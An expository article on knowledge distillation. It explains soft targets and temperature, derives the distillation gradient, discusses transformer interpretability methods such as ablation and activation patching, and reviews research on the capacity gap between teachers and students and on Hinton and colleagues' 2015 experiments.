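# Knowledge distillation from neural networks: soft targets, hidden layers and single components

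## What is copied when one network is trained to imitate another

Knowledge distillation means training one neural network, the student, to imitate an already trained network, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to get a small model that performs nearly as well as a large one. Researchers who study how networks work also use it to train a simple module to imitate one part of a network, hoping that people can understand the module more easily than the original. How much either kind of copy reveals about the teacher depends on what the student is trained to reproduce, which may be anything from the teacher's final answers to the output of a single layer.

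### From an input to a set of probabilities

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It multiplies its input by adjustable numbers (the weights, or parameters), adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and repeats. The intermediate results are its activations. A classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, ends with one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be of any size and either sign. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

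$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $q_i$ its probability. Suppose an image classifier gives a photograph the logits 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for car. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. (Distillation usually divides the logits by a number called the temperature first. In ordinary use that number is 1, as here.)

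A language model does the same thing with many more classes. Its input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its classes are all the tokens in its vocabulary. It outputs each token's probability of coming next.

Training usually measures the error in a network's probabilities with cross-entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$, where $p$ is the target distribution and $q$ is the network's. If the target is the correct label, with probability 1 on dog and 0 elsewhere, the cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.665$, or 0.41. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i \ln (p_i/q_i)$, measures how far $q$ is from $p$ and is zero only when the two are equal. It equals the cross-entropy minus a term that depends only on $p$. When a fixed teacher supplies $p$, that term is constant, so minimizing either measure trains the student in the same way. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural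 Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) uses cross-entropy and *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) uses KL divergence, but this difference doesn't change what the student learns.

Suppose the classifier above is the teacher, and a student's logits for the same photograph are 2 for dog, 0 for cat and 1 for car. Both networks predict "dog" with probability 0.665, so both have a cross-entropy of 0.41 against the correct label. The KL divergence from teacher to student is still 0.155, because the student swaps the teacher's probabilities for cat and car. The student therefore matches the teacher's accuracy on this image without matching its full output distribution.

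### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture in a way that makes its parts easier to analyze separately. The network first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total kept at each token's position. Attention and MLP layers then alternate, each computing an output from the current total and adding it to that total. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts the last total into logits. Because each layer only adds to the total, the logits are (up to a rescaling step) a sum of contributions from the embedding and each later component.

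An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, each moving information between positions. A head computes a value vector at every position, takes a weighted average of these vectors, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the receiving position. The weights form the attention pattern, which the head computes by comparing a "query" vector from the receiving position with a "key" vector from each position it might draw on. The query and key matrices therefore determine which positions the head draws on, while the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them.

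A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies a non-linear function and projects the result back down. A transformer with no layers could predict the next token only from the current one. It could learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but nothing that depends on an earlier word. GPT-2 small, which researchers have used for much of this work, has 12 layers of each type and 12 heads in each attention layer, for a total of 144 heads.

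### Finding out what a component does

Researchers can seldom tell what an attention head or an MLP layer does by reading its weights, so they intervene on it and measure the effect with a number such as the logit difference. In the unfinished sentence "Mary and John were cooking, and John passed the salt to", the right continuation is "Mary" and the tempting wrong one is "John". The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, which equals $\ln(p_{\text{Mary}}/p_{\text{John}})$. A difference of $x$ means that "Mary" is $e^x$ times as probable as "John".

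Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to other measures. Components add to the logits, so a component can easily shift the difference by a fixed amount, whereas raising a logit by 2 may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The subtraction also cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as the effect of a component that only detects that a name comes next. However, the difference can also rise because the wrong answer has become less likely, which may happen when the whole network is damaged. The KL divergence between the outputs before and after an intervention reflects every change, including many unrelated to the task.

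Ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting its output with zeros (zero ablation) or with its average over a dataset (mean ablation). The average is a slightly better choice, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Haskins and Adams used a version of mean ablation on GPT-2 in a task of continuing a series of numbers. In the intact model, the average logit difference between the right and wrong numbers was 6.12, which makes the right number about 450 times as probable as the wrong one. When they ablated the heads and MLP layers that they had identified as the circuit for the task, the difference fell to −0.28, which makes the wrong number slightly more probable.

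Ablation is imprecise because one activation may carry several pieces of information at once, such as that the text is English, that it states a fact, and that it concerns the Colosseum. Activation patching changes one of these and keeps the rest fixed. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing the output of one MLP layer with the saved version. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, that layer's output carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for each layer shows where the model carries such information, but only for what differs between the two prompts. A component that represents "the answer is a city" would not show up, since both prompts call for one.

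The direction of the patch matters too. Copying an activation from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behavior, and copying from the corrupted run into the clean one tests whether it is necessary. An activation can pass one test and fail the other. If either of two heads can do a job alone, corrupting one at a time changes nothing, and an experimenter who tried only that would conclude that neither matters. Real models contain such backup heads. In the Mary and John task, ablating the heads that copy the name causes other heads to start copying it, and by one estimate that Heimersheim and Nanda report, these make up for about 70% of the loss.

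### Knowledge as a mapping

Distillation began as a way to reduce computation. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of many separately trained models, is usually more accurate than any one of them but requires far too much computation to run for many users. In 2006 Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil compressed ensembles into single neural networks. As Ba and Caruana recount in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, the three researchers passed unlabeled data through the ensemble, recorded its scores, and trained the small network on those scores instead of the original labels. The small networks had a thousandth of the ensembles' parameters and were often just as accurate.

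Hinton and colleagues took up the idea, named it distillation and offered a reason why so few people had pursued it. People tend to equate what a network has learned with the values of its weights, which makes it hard to see how the knowledge could be moved into a network of a different shape. Hinton and colleagues proposed treating knowledge as a learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors that isn't tied to any particular set of weights. In the slides for their talk, *Dark knowledge*, they said more bluntly to forget the models and their parameters and "focus on the function".

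Ba and Caruana's results show that a student can learn part of its teacher's mapping from inputs to outputs without copying its weights. Their teacher for a speech task was an ensemble of nine deep convolutional networks with a phone error rate of 18.5% (a phone is a single speech sound). The student had one non-linear hidden layer, so its weights could not correspond to the teacher's in any obvious way. It reached 21.6%, compared with 23.1% for a shallow network of about the same size trained on the correct labels, and slightly beat an ordinary deep network with as many parameters. Even a student fifteen times larger only reached 20.0%, a shortfall that Ba and Caruana attributed to a lack of unlabeled data.

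The student can also be trained to match either the teacher's probabilities or the logits from which they are computed. The logits 10, 20 and 30 give exactly the same probabilities as −10, 0 and 10, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Ba and Caruana argue that a teacher that produces these two sets of logits for two inputs models those inputs very differently, and they train the student on logits to preserve the distinction. This distinction may not be part of what the teacher has learned, since it never affects a prediction.

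### The same mapping by different means

Two networks can produce the same output for every input but compute it in different ways. Sun and Toneva (2026) illustrate this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* with the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. A program can sort the list and check the order, or it can look for duplicates by counting. They wrote transformers by hand for four sorting procedures and two counting procedures, and generated a hundred variants of each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, but a score comparing their internal activations averaged 0.43 between sorting procedures and 0.01 between a sorting procedure and a counting one. Cognitive science had terms for this distinction well before neural networks became common. As *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) explains, two systems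 are weakly equivalent in Zenon Pylyshyn's sense if they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm on the same functional architecture.

Two networks can work differently inside even when their outputs are identical, not just similar in accuracy. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two tiny networks, one in which four units all feed into one another and one in which signals only pass forward along a chain. At a delay of two steps, the two networks have identical output probabilities for every input. No number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell them apart, but recording one interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

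That pair is artificial, but trained language models also differ internally. A study by He and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture on the Mary and John task, where all six are between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. To switch the answer more than 90% of the time, they had to patch three heads from another prompt in GPT-2 small and two in each of the others. With a threshold of 95%, the count varied between two and three even among models that differed only in random seed.

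A better-known example is in dispute. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 59, and found that the networks place the numbers around a circle. Some networks, called "clock" networks, then add the two angles, which requires multiplication. Others, called "pizza" networks, average the two points and determine which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in, which doesn't require multiplication. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded a network of each type and found nearly the same flat disc of activations in both, with two directions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. They conclude that there is only one algorithm. The disagreement is partly about how finely to distinguish algorithms, and the activations alone may not settle it. However,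 the logit of the correct answer depends strongly on the distance between the two numbers in the pizza network but not in the clock network. Comparing full sets of logits would reveal this difference, which doesn't show up in accuracy.

### Outputs, insides and single components

Distillation, as Hinton and colleagues describe it, trains the student to copy the teacher's outputs. The student can have any architecture, because only its probabilities have to match the teacher's. The natural test is how closely they match on new inputs, which researchers call the student's fidelity. High fidelity is evidence that the two networks produce similar outputs on inputs like those in the test, but very little evidence that they work similarly inside. For example, Haskins and Adams found a head in GPT-2 that attends to earlier mentions of a repeated item, but no counterpart to it in DistilGPT2, which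 was distilled from GPT-2.

For the student to work the way the teacher does, it must learn to match the teacher's internal activations as well as its outputs. These activations can come from certain layers or from the few heads that carry out a task. The two networks' activations may differ in size and arrangement, so researchers often compare them using a learned conversion or a similarity score such as CKA. They must also choose which part of the student to match to which part of the teacher. Even a close match shows mainly that similar information is present at that point. Ablation and patching can test whether later layers use it in the same way.

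The third task is to copy a single component in order to interpret it, leaving the rest of the teacher unchanged. The researcher records the component's inputs and outputs, then trains or writes a substitute that reproduces the outputs from the inputs. The substitute might be a short program in place of an attention head, or a transcoder (a wide layer with few units active at a time) in place of an MLP layer. The researcher then puts the substitute into the original network, and the change in the network's predictions shows how much of the component's behavior the substitute failed to capture. The substitute may be much larger than the original, as long as people can follow it. But it still copies only the mapping from inputs to outputs. A perfect substitute for an MLP layer would show what the layer adds to the residual stream for any given input, but the layer's own neurons might compute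 it differently.

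## Training a student on soft targets

The standard method of output distillation is the one that Hinton and colleagues described in 2015. Ordinary training uses hard targets, meaning the single correct label for each example. In distillation the student learns from soft targets, the teacher's full probability distribution over the answers. A well-trained classifier is often so confident that its soft targets hardly differ from the hard ones, so the method flattens them by dividing every logit by a temperature, $T$:

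$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a teacher gives a photograph the logits 10 for dog, 5 for cat and 1 for car. At $T = 1$, the ordinary softmax, its probabilities are about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.0001. At $T = 5$ the logits become 2, 1 and 0.2, and the probabilities become 0.65, 0.24 and 0.11. The order of the classes stays the same at any temperature, but at $T = 5$ the probabilities of cat and car are large enough to affect the student's training.

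### The procedure

1. Train the teacher in the usual way, at $T = 1$.
2. Choose a transfer set, the inputs on which the student will imitate the teacher.
3. Run the teacher on each of these inputs and compute its probabilities at a raised temperature.
4. Train the student to match them, computing the student's probabilities at the same temperature.
5. Run the finished student at $T = 1$.

The student needs the same temperature as the teacher during training (step 4) because it will be used at $T = 1$ afterwards (step 5). If it matches the teacher's flattened probabilities exactly at the shared temperature, its logits can differ from the teacher's only by a constant, so the two networks will also agree at $T = 1$. A student trained at $T = 1$ on targets made at $T = 5$ would learn logits a fifth as far apart as the teacher's, so it would be far less confident than the teacher when used.

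When the teacher is an ensemble, Hinton and colleagues take the arithmetic or geometric mean of its members' probabilities. Ba and Caruana average the members' logits, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling it to sum to 1.

The transfer set needs no labels, since the teacher supplies the targets. Hinton and colleagues found that the teacher's own training set works well. Ba and Caruana preferred a much larger set of new inputs, because a teacher may have overfitted its training examples, making its outputs on them a poorer guide to how it treats other inputs. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, they added a million images from the larger collection that contains CIFAR-10 to the 50,000 training images. They had no extra data for their speech task, so they had to reuse the training data.

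### The gradient on each logit

Training adjusts the student's weights by following the gradient of the loss, which starts with how the loss changes as each of the student's logits changes. Let $z_i$ be the student's logits and $q_i$ its probabilities at temperature $T$, and let $v_i$ and $p_i$ be the teacher's. The loss for one input is the cross-entropy $C = -\sum_j p_j \ln q_j$. From the definition of the softmax,

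$$\ln q_j = \frac{z_j}{T} - \ln \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

Raising $z_i$ changes the first term only when $j = i$, at a rate of $1/T$, and changes the second term at a rate of $q_i/T$ for every $j$. Weighting these changes by $p_j$ and adding them up gives

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} = -\frac{1}{T}\Big(p_i - q_i \sum_j p_j\Big) = \frac{q_i - p_i}{T}$$

since the teacher's probabilities sum to 1. The gradient on each logit is therefore the difference between the two networks' probabilities for that class, divided by the temperature.

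At high temperatures this takes a simpler form. When $x$ is small, $e^x$ is close to $1 + x$. If the student's logits for this input average zero, the exponentials of all $N$ classes then add up to about $N$, so its probability for class $i$ is roughly

$$q_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\left(1 + \frac{z_i}{T}\right)$$

The same holds for the teacher, with $v_i$ in place of $z_i$. Subtracting the teacher's probability from the student's and dividing by $T$ leaves

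$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{z_i - v_i}{N T^2}$$

To test the approximation, suppose a student's logits for the same photograph are 6, 4 and 2. At $T = 5$, its probabilities are about 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. Subtracting the teacher's probabilities and dividing by 5 gives exact gradients of −0.036 for dog, 0.015 for cat and 0.021 for car. A negative gradient means training will raise the logit. The approximate formula uses logits with each network's average subtracted, which are 2, 0 and −2 for the student and 4.67, −0.33 and −4.33 for the teacher. The formula then gives gradients of −0.036, 0.004 and 0.031.

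The exact gradient and the formula for its limit agree on dog but divide the correction differently between cat and car. The limit is proportional to the gap between the two networks' logits, which is seven times as large for car as for cat. The exact gradient is only 1.4 times as large for car as for cat, and at $T = 1$ it is only a seventh as large. For any class, the exact gradient can't exceed the larger of the two networks' probabilities divided by $T$. If both networks give a class a very low logit, both probabilities are close to zero, so even a large error in the student's logit has little effect on training. Raising the temperature gradually removes this suppression.

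Giving a teacher's very negative logits less weight could help or hurt the student. Hinton and colleagues point out that the teacher's training hardly constrains these logits, since lowering a probability from one in a million to one in a billion barely changes the loss. The logits may therefore be mostly noise, but they may also contain useful information about which wrong answers the teacher gives higher probability. Hinton and colleagues left the question to experiment.

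### Matching logits directly

The earlier method of Caruana and his collaborators skips the softmax and minimizes the squared difference between the two networks' logits, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (z_i - v_i)^2$. Its gradient, $z_i - v_i$, is the same as the high-temperature gradient apart from the constant factor $1/(NT^2)$, so Hinton and colleagues call logit matching a special case of distillation.

The equivalence depends on the zero averages, however. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, worked out the limit without assuming them. Multiplied by $T^2$, the gradient approaches

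$$\frac{1}{N}(z_i - v_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_j (z_j - v_j)$$

which is the same formula applied to logits with their averages removed. Squared error on the raw logits also forces the student's average to match the teacher's, whereas distillation leaves it free. In their experiments the teacher's logits did add up to nearly zero, but the student's drifted further from zero as the temperature rose. *A Note on Knowledge Distillation Loss Function for Object Classification* (2021) comes to a similar conclusion: the two methods are equivalent only at infinite temperature and when both networks start with equal averages. None of this drift affects predictions, which depend only on the differences between logits.

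Training on soft targets at a high temperature gives about the same accuracy as training with squared error on the logits. Kim, Oh and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-100, using a larger network of the same family as its teacher. The student's accuracy was 72.7% when trained on the labels alone, 72.9% on soft targets at $T = 1$, 74.9% at $T = 5$, 75.2% at $T = 20$, and 75.5% with either the infinite-temperature gradient or squared error on the logits. Across five students, squared error matched the best temperature or beat it by at most about 0.3 points. The researchers preferred distillation at a low temperature when some of the training labels were wrong, because a student that copies every logit closely also copies what the teacher learned from the wrong labels.

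Ba and Caruana had earlier found that students learned clearly better from logits than from probabilities. They give the example of a teacher that outputs probabilities of 0.000000002, 0.00004 and 0.9999. A student trained on these with cross-entropy will concentrate on the third class and easily ignore the other two, whereas a student trained on the corresponding logits of 10, 20 and 30 will learn from all three. This comparison is less relevant to high-temperature distillation, which addresses the same problem by raising the small probabilities.

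### Adding the correct labels

When the transfer set has labels, the student can learn from them too. Hinton and colleagues found that this helps. A small student usually can't match the soft targets exactly, and it is better for its errors to lean toward the correct answer. The combined loss is a weighted average of two cross-entropies, written $H$ here:

$$L = (1 - \lambda)\, H\big(y,\, q^{(1)}\big) + \lambda\, T^2\, H\big(p^{(T)},\, q^{(T)}\big)$$

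Here $y$ is the hard target, the superscripts give the temperature, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the soft targets. Both terms use the same student logits, but the first sets $T = 1$.

The factor $T^2$ compensates for the gradient of the soft term, which shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T^2$ as the temperature rises. One factor of $1/T$ comes from dividing the logits by the temperature. The other appears because a high temperature brings both networks' probabilities close to uniform, so the difference between them shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. Without the correction, an engineer who doubled the temperature would also cut the influence of the soft targets to about a quarter, and couldn't tell which of the two changes had affected the student.

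The correction is only exact in the limit, as the running example shows. These are the gradients on the student's three logits, with the soft ones already multiplied by $T^2$:

| Target | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (dog), $T = 1$ | −0.133 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Soft, $T = 1$ | −0.126 | 0.111 | 0.016 |
| Soft, $T = 5$ | −0.902 | 0.381 | 0.521 |
| Soft, $T = 20$ | −0.933 | 0.199 | 0.735 |
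| Soft, high-temperature limit | −0.889 | 0.111 | 0.778 |

At $T = 1$ this teacher is so confident that its soft targets give the student almost the same information as the label. The overall size of the gradient grows about sevenfold between $T = 1$ and $T = 5$, so the soft targets gain a lot of influence even though $\lambda$ stays the same. Between $T = 5$ and the limit, the gradient's overall size barely changes, as intended.

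Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the hard targets, although they used a relative weight of 0.5 on them in speech recognition. Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, and Kim, Oh and colleagues both describe a customary setting with $T$ between 3 and 5 that, in their form of the loss, puts 0.9 on the hard targets and 0.1 on the soft ones. In the example at $T = 5$, those weights give the dog logit nearly equal gradients, −0.12 from the label and −0.09 from the teacher, so the setting favors the hard targets much less than the weights suggest. The two papers also use $\alpha$ for different terms, so it isn't safe to copy a value without its formula.

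Later experiments mostly favor giving the soft targets most or all of the weight. Kim, Oh and colleagues varied this weight together with the temperature and found that test accuracy rose with the weight, so they dropped the labels. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, found a similar pattern with language models. The student's loss was nearly flat for any $\lambda$ above 0.5, and lower values were better only when the teacher was particularly weak. They recommend $\lambda = 1$ as a default.

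On ImageNet, a much harder image task with photographs in 1,000 classes, soft targets instead raised the student's error. Cho and Hariharan's 18-layer student, ResNet18, had an error rate of 30.2% when trained on the labels alone and 30.8% when it also learned from a 34-layer teacher. The soft targets helped early in training but hurt toward the end. Cho and Hariharan suspected that the student was too small to fit both the labels and the teacher's outputs, and that it fit the labels less well as it matched the teacher more closely. When they removed the soft term partway through and finished training on the labels alone, the error fell to 29.2%. The weight on the soft term can therefore change during training, and a student that seems to gain nothing from its teacher may do better if that term is removed sooner.

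At $T = 1$ the combined loss is a cross-entropy against a blend of the label and the teacher's probabilities, as Kim, Ji and colleagues (2020) note in *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets*. If the label is dog, the teacher gives dog 0.665 and the other two classes 0.245 and 0.090, and the weights are equal, then the student is trained to match the distribution 0.833, 0.122 and 0.045. At any other temperature, the two terms compute the student's probabilities at different temperatures, so no single target can replace the two.

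### Choosing the temperature

Hinton and colleagues tested temperatures on handwritten digits, using students with two hidden layers. When each layer had 300 or more units, every temperature above 8 gave fairly similar results. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked significantly better than higher or lower ones. They took this as evidence that ignoring the very negative logits helps a student that is too small to learn everything, and a moderate temperature allows this.

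For years most work on images used temperatures between 1 and 5. Frank and Davis (2026), in *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation*, tried nine temperatures from 1 to 40 on every combination of two teachers, two students and two datasets (CIFAR-100 and a set of 37 cat and dog breeds). They trained the students without hard targets. With long training, accuracy usually rose from $T = 1$ to about $T = 10$ and then leveled off, but the gains were modest. One student that started from random weights went from 88.4% on the breeds at $T = 1$ to 89.6% at $T = 40$, and a student that had already been pretrained and fine-tuned gained only about 0.2 points. Frank and Davis also tested seven newer ways of using the teacher's outputs, several of which adjust the temperature, and none consistently beat a single fixed temperature shared by both networks.

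The best temperature depended on how Frank and Davis trained the student. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), low temperatures did much better in short runs, but high ones overtook them in long runs. With AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, the temperature mattered much less. This may be partly because their loss omits the $T^2$ factor, so under SGD a high temperature also makes the steps much smaller and the student needs longer to train. AdamW largely cancels that effect. When distilling with SGD, it therefore helps to include the factor, even with no hard targets to balance, or to retune the learning rate for each temperature.

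The best temperature also depended on what the teacher had learned about the classes. High temperatures worked when Frank and Davis pretrained the teacher on ImageNet, fine-tuned it briefly, and used classes that ImageNet also contains. With teachers trained from scratch, $T = 1$ was often best. Low temperatures also worked best on a dataset of car models, and Frank and Davis suspected that this was because ImageNet has only generic categories such as "passenger car". To test this, they used two bird datasets, each with 52 classes and the same number of images. Higher temperatures helped on new photographs of ImageNet's own bird classes, but the trend reversed when they split generic classes such as "magpie" into individual species. A high temperature magnifies the teacher's small probabilities, which are mostly noise if the teacher has not learned which classes resemble each other.

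Language models seem to need no softening. Busbridge and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.5 to 10 with students of 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters, and $T = 1$ was best at every size. Temperatures above 3 gave worse results, especially for the smaller students. They argue that text usually has many reasonable continuations, so the teacher's ordinary probabilities are already spread out, and the student should learn their exact proportions. They also suggest that earlier studies preferred higher temperatures because those students saw the same data repeatedly, while theirs didn't. The metric may also matter, since the image studies count how often the top answer is right, while Busbridge and colleagues measure cross-entropy, which penalizes wrong probabilities even when the student ranks the answers correctly. $T = 1$ is a sensible starting point for language models. For a classifier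 with a well-pretrained teacher, temperatures up to 10 or beyond are worth trying.

### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Cho and Hariharan showed in 2019 that the most accurate teacher does not always produce the most accurate student. On CIFAR-10, their small student had an error rate of 8.75% without a teacher. A teacher twice as wide, with an error rate of 6.3%, reduced the student's error rate to 7.6%. A teacher eight times as wide had an error rate of 4.4% but reduced the student's only to 8.0%. On ImageNet, when training used soft targets throughout, ResNet18's error rate rose from 30.6% to 31.0% as its teacher grew from 18 layers to 50. These differences are small (repeated runs on CIFAR-10 varied by 0.1 to 0.3 points), but they recurred across several network families.

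Cho and Hariharan attributed this to a gap in capacity, meaning that the student is too small to represent what the large teacher has learned. As evidence, they cited how often the student and teacher disagree. For one student, disagreement on new images rose from 6.3% with a teacher three times as wide to 7.0% with one eight times as wide. But disagreement on the training images was 1.7% with either teacher, which suggests that the student could imitate the larger teacher on familiar images but did not carry this over to new ones. For a deeper student, disagreement rose on the training images too, but only from 0.23% to 0.31%.

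Distilling first into a medium-sized network and then into the small one didn't help, but stopping the teacher's training early did. A 50-layer teacher stopped after 35 passes through ImageNet had an error rate of 27.0%, compared with 23.9% when fully trained, yet its student had a slightly lower error rate (29.05% instead of 29.35%, in both cases with the soft term removed partway through). On CIFAR-10, all the early-stopped versions of the largest teachers produced better students than the best of the fully trained teachers.

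Cho and Hariharan also considered a simpler explanation, that larger teachers are so confident that their soft targets are nearly hard ones. They rejected it because raising the temperature to 20 didn't remove the effect. Frank and Davis's results suggest that this test can't rule it out. When they fine-tuned a teacher for longer, it became more confident and spread the remaining probability more evenly over the wrong classes, and its students got worse. A higher temperature makes the wrong classes' probabilities larger, but it can't restore differences between them that the teacher has lost. Long training can therefore make a teacher worse for students of any size, because its soft targets contain less information.

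For language models, Busbridge and colleagues separated the teacher's size from its quality. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and found that a teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's own loss, $L_T$ (its cross-entropy on real text). A large teacher and a small one with the same loss produce equally good students. As the teacher's loss fell, the student's fell too at first, and eventually rose again. In the formula that they fitted to these results, when the teacher is much stronger than the student, the student's loss is roughly

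$$L_S \approx L_T + \frac{k}{L_T^{2.55}}$$

where $k$ depends on the student's size and the amount of text it trains on. A better teacher lowers the first term but raises the second, which represents the student's difficulty in imitating it. Larger students and longer training make $k$ smaller, so they can benefit from better teachers.

Busbridge and colleagues also proved that a gap of this kind can arise in a simple mathematical setting, where a network is a weighted sum of fixed building-block functions and the overall size of its weights is limited. Suppose the true function uses eight blocks with a weight of 1 each, the student can use only the first four, and the square root of the sum of each network's squared weights can't exceed 2. A teacher with the same four blocks learns their weights exactly, and the student copies them. Both have an error of 2 because they miss the other four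 blocks. A teacher with all eight blocks has to shrink the first four weights to make room for the others, and every weight ends up at 0.71. Its error drops to 0.83, but the student can copy only the first four shrunken weights, so the student's error rises to 2.08. Real networks have no such explicit limit, so this example shows that the effect is possible, but not that it causes the gap in practice.

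The most recent evidence suggests that engineers needn't worry much about the capacity gap when one teacher is clearly stronger. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) studied students that learn from reasoning written by a larger language model. They repeated an earlier experiment on mathematics problems that had found a gap, and added the student's scores from before distillation. In most cases distillation had made the student worse, so the original experiment had mostly compared how much each teacher harmed the student. The earlier study had also kept only the problems that both teachers solved, which discarded the extra correct examples that a stronger teacher provides.

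Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were well ahead of the students, and used all of each teacher's correct answers for training. When they compared teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, they saw signs of a capacity gap in 8 of the 11 tasks where distillation helped consistently. When they compared a teacher that reasons briefly with one that reasons at length, they saw signs of a gap in 2 of 10. These were mostly single runs on small test sets, and no gap appeared reliably when they repeated four of the tasks with three random seeds. On the tasks where the teachers differed most in accuracy, the stronger teacher produced students that were as good or better, mainly because it supplied more correct examples. Text sampled from a teacher doesn't include the teacher's probabilities, so these results don't rule out a gap for soft targets. But their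 first check, testing the student before distillation as well as after, applies to either method and takes very little extra work.

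## What soft targets carry and why they help

Hinton and colleagues argued that much of what a teacher has learned lies in the small probabilities it gives to wrong answers. A good classifier shown a photograph of a BMW will give "garbage truck" a very low probability and "carrot" a far lower one, because a car looks more like a truck than like a vegetable. Their experiments show that students gain a lot from soft targets, but researchers still disagree about how much of that gain comes from the information about wrong answers.

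### The 2015 experiments

Hinton and colleagues first tried the method on MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Their teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units. They trained it with dropout (switching off random units during training, which reduces overfitting) and on images shifted by up to two pixels, and it made 67 test errors. A smaller network with 800 units per layer, trained on the labels without dropout or shifted images, made 146. When the same small network was also trained to match the teacher's soft targets at $T = 20$, it made 74. The transfer set contained no shifted images, so Hinton and colleagues concluded that the soft targets had passed on some of what the teacher learned from the shifted images. The comparison favors distillation, though, because the network that made 146 errors had no protection against overfitting.

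They then removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 test images of a 3. Most of the errors occurred because the bias that the last layer adds to the logit for 3 was far too low, since 3 had never been the right answer in training. Raising the bias by 3.5 reduced the errors to 109, with only 14 on 3s. The student therefore recognized 98.6% of the test 3s, although it had never seen a 3 in training. This figure is slightly inflated because Hinton and colleagues chose 3.5 to give the best results on the test set. The student could learn what a 3 looks like only from the probability of 3 that the teacher assigned to images of other digits, which is higher for a 2 or an 8 that resembles a 3. Even when the transfer set contained only 7s and 8s, a similar correction reduced the student's error rate from 47.3% to 13.2%.

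"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tests distillation on speech recognition, using networks with 85 million parameters that assign one of 14,000 labels to each short frame of sound. One network trained on 2,000 hours of labeled speech classified 58.9% of test frames correctly. Averaging the predictions of ten such networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, raised this to 61.1%. A student the size of one of these networks, distilled from the ten, reached 60.8%. The word error rate fell from 10.9% for the single network to 10.7% for both the ensemble and the student.

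Soft targets made a much larger difference when the student had little data. With 3% of the speech data and hard targets, accuracy peaked at 44.5% and then dropped sharply, so Hinton and colleagues had to stop training early. With soft targets from a network trained on all the data, the student settled at 57.0% without early stopping. The hard-target network was more accurate on its own training frames (67.3%, compared with 65.4%), so the soft targets helped by reducing overfitting. The student still depended indirectly on the other 97% of the data, because the teacher had learned from it.

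The last experiment used JFT, an internal Google collection of 100 million images in 15,000 classes. Training a full ensemble would have taken years, so Hinton and colleagues kept one general network and added 61 specialists. Each specialist started from the general network's weights and concentrated on 300 classes that are easy to confuse, such as different kinds of bridge. Together they raised accuracy from 25.0% to 26.1%. This result shows that specialists can improve a possible teacher, but Hinton and colleagues had not yet tested whether the improvement could be distilled back into one network.

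### Class similarities or softer labels

The experiment without 3s is strong evidence that soft targets contain information about how classes resemble each other. But soft targets also discourage the student from becoming extremely confident, and they would do this even if the probabilities of the wrong answers were meaningless. Engineers can get the same effect without a teacher by label smoothing, which takes a small share $\alpha$ of the probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes:

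$$y_i' = (1 - \alpha)\,y_i + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Kim, Ji and colleagues point out that this is the same as distilling at $T = 1$ from a teacher that gives every class equal probability on every input.

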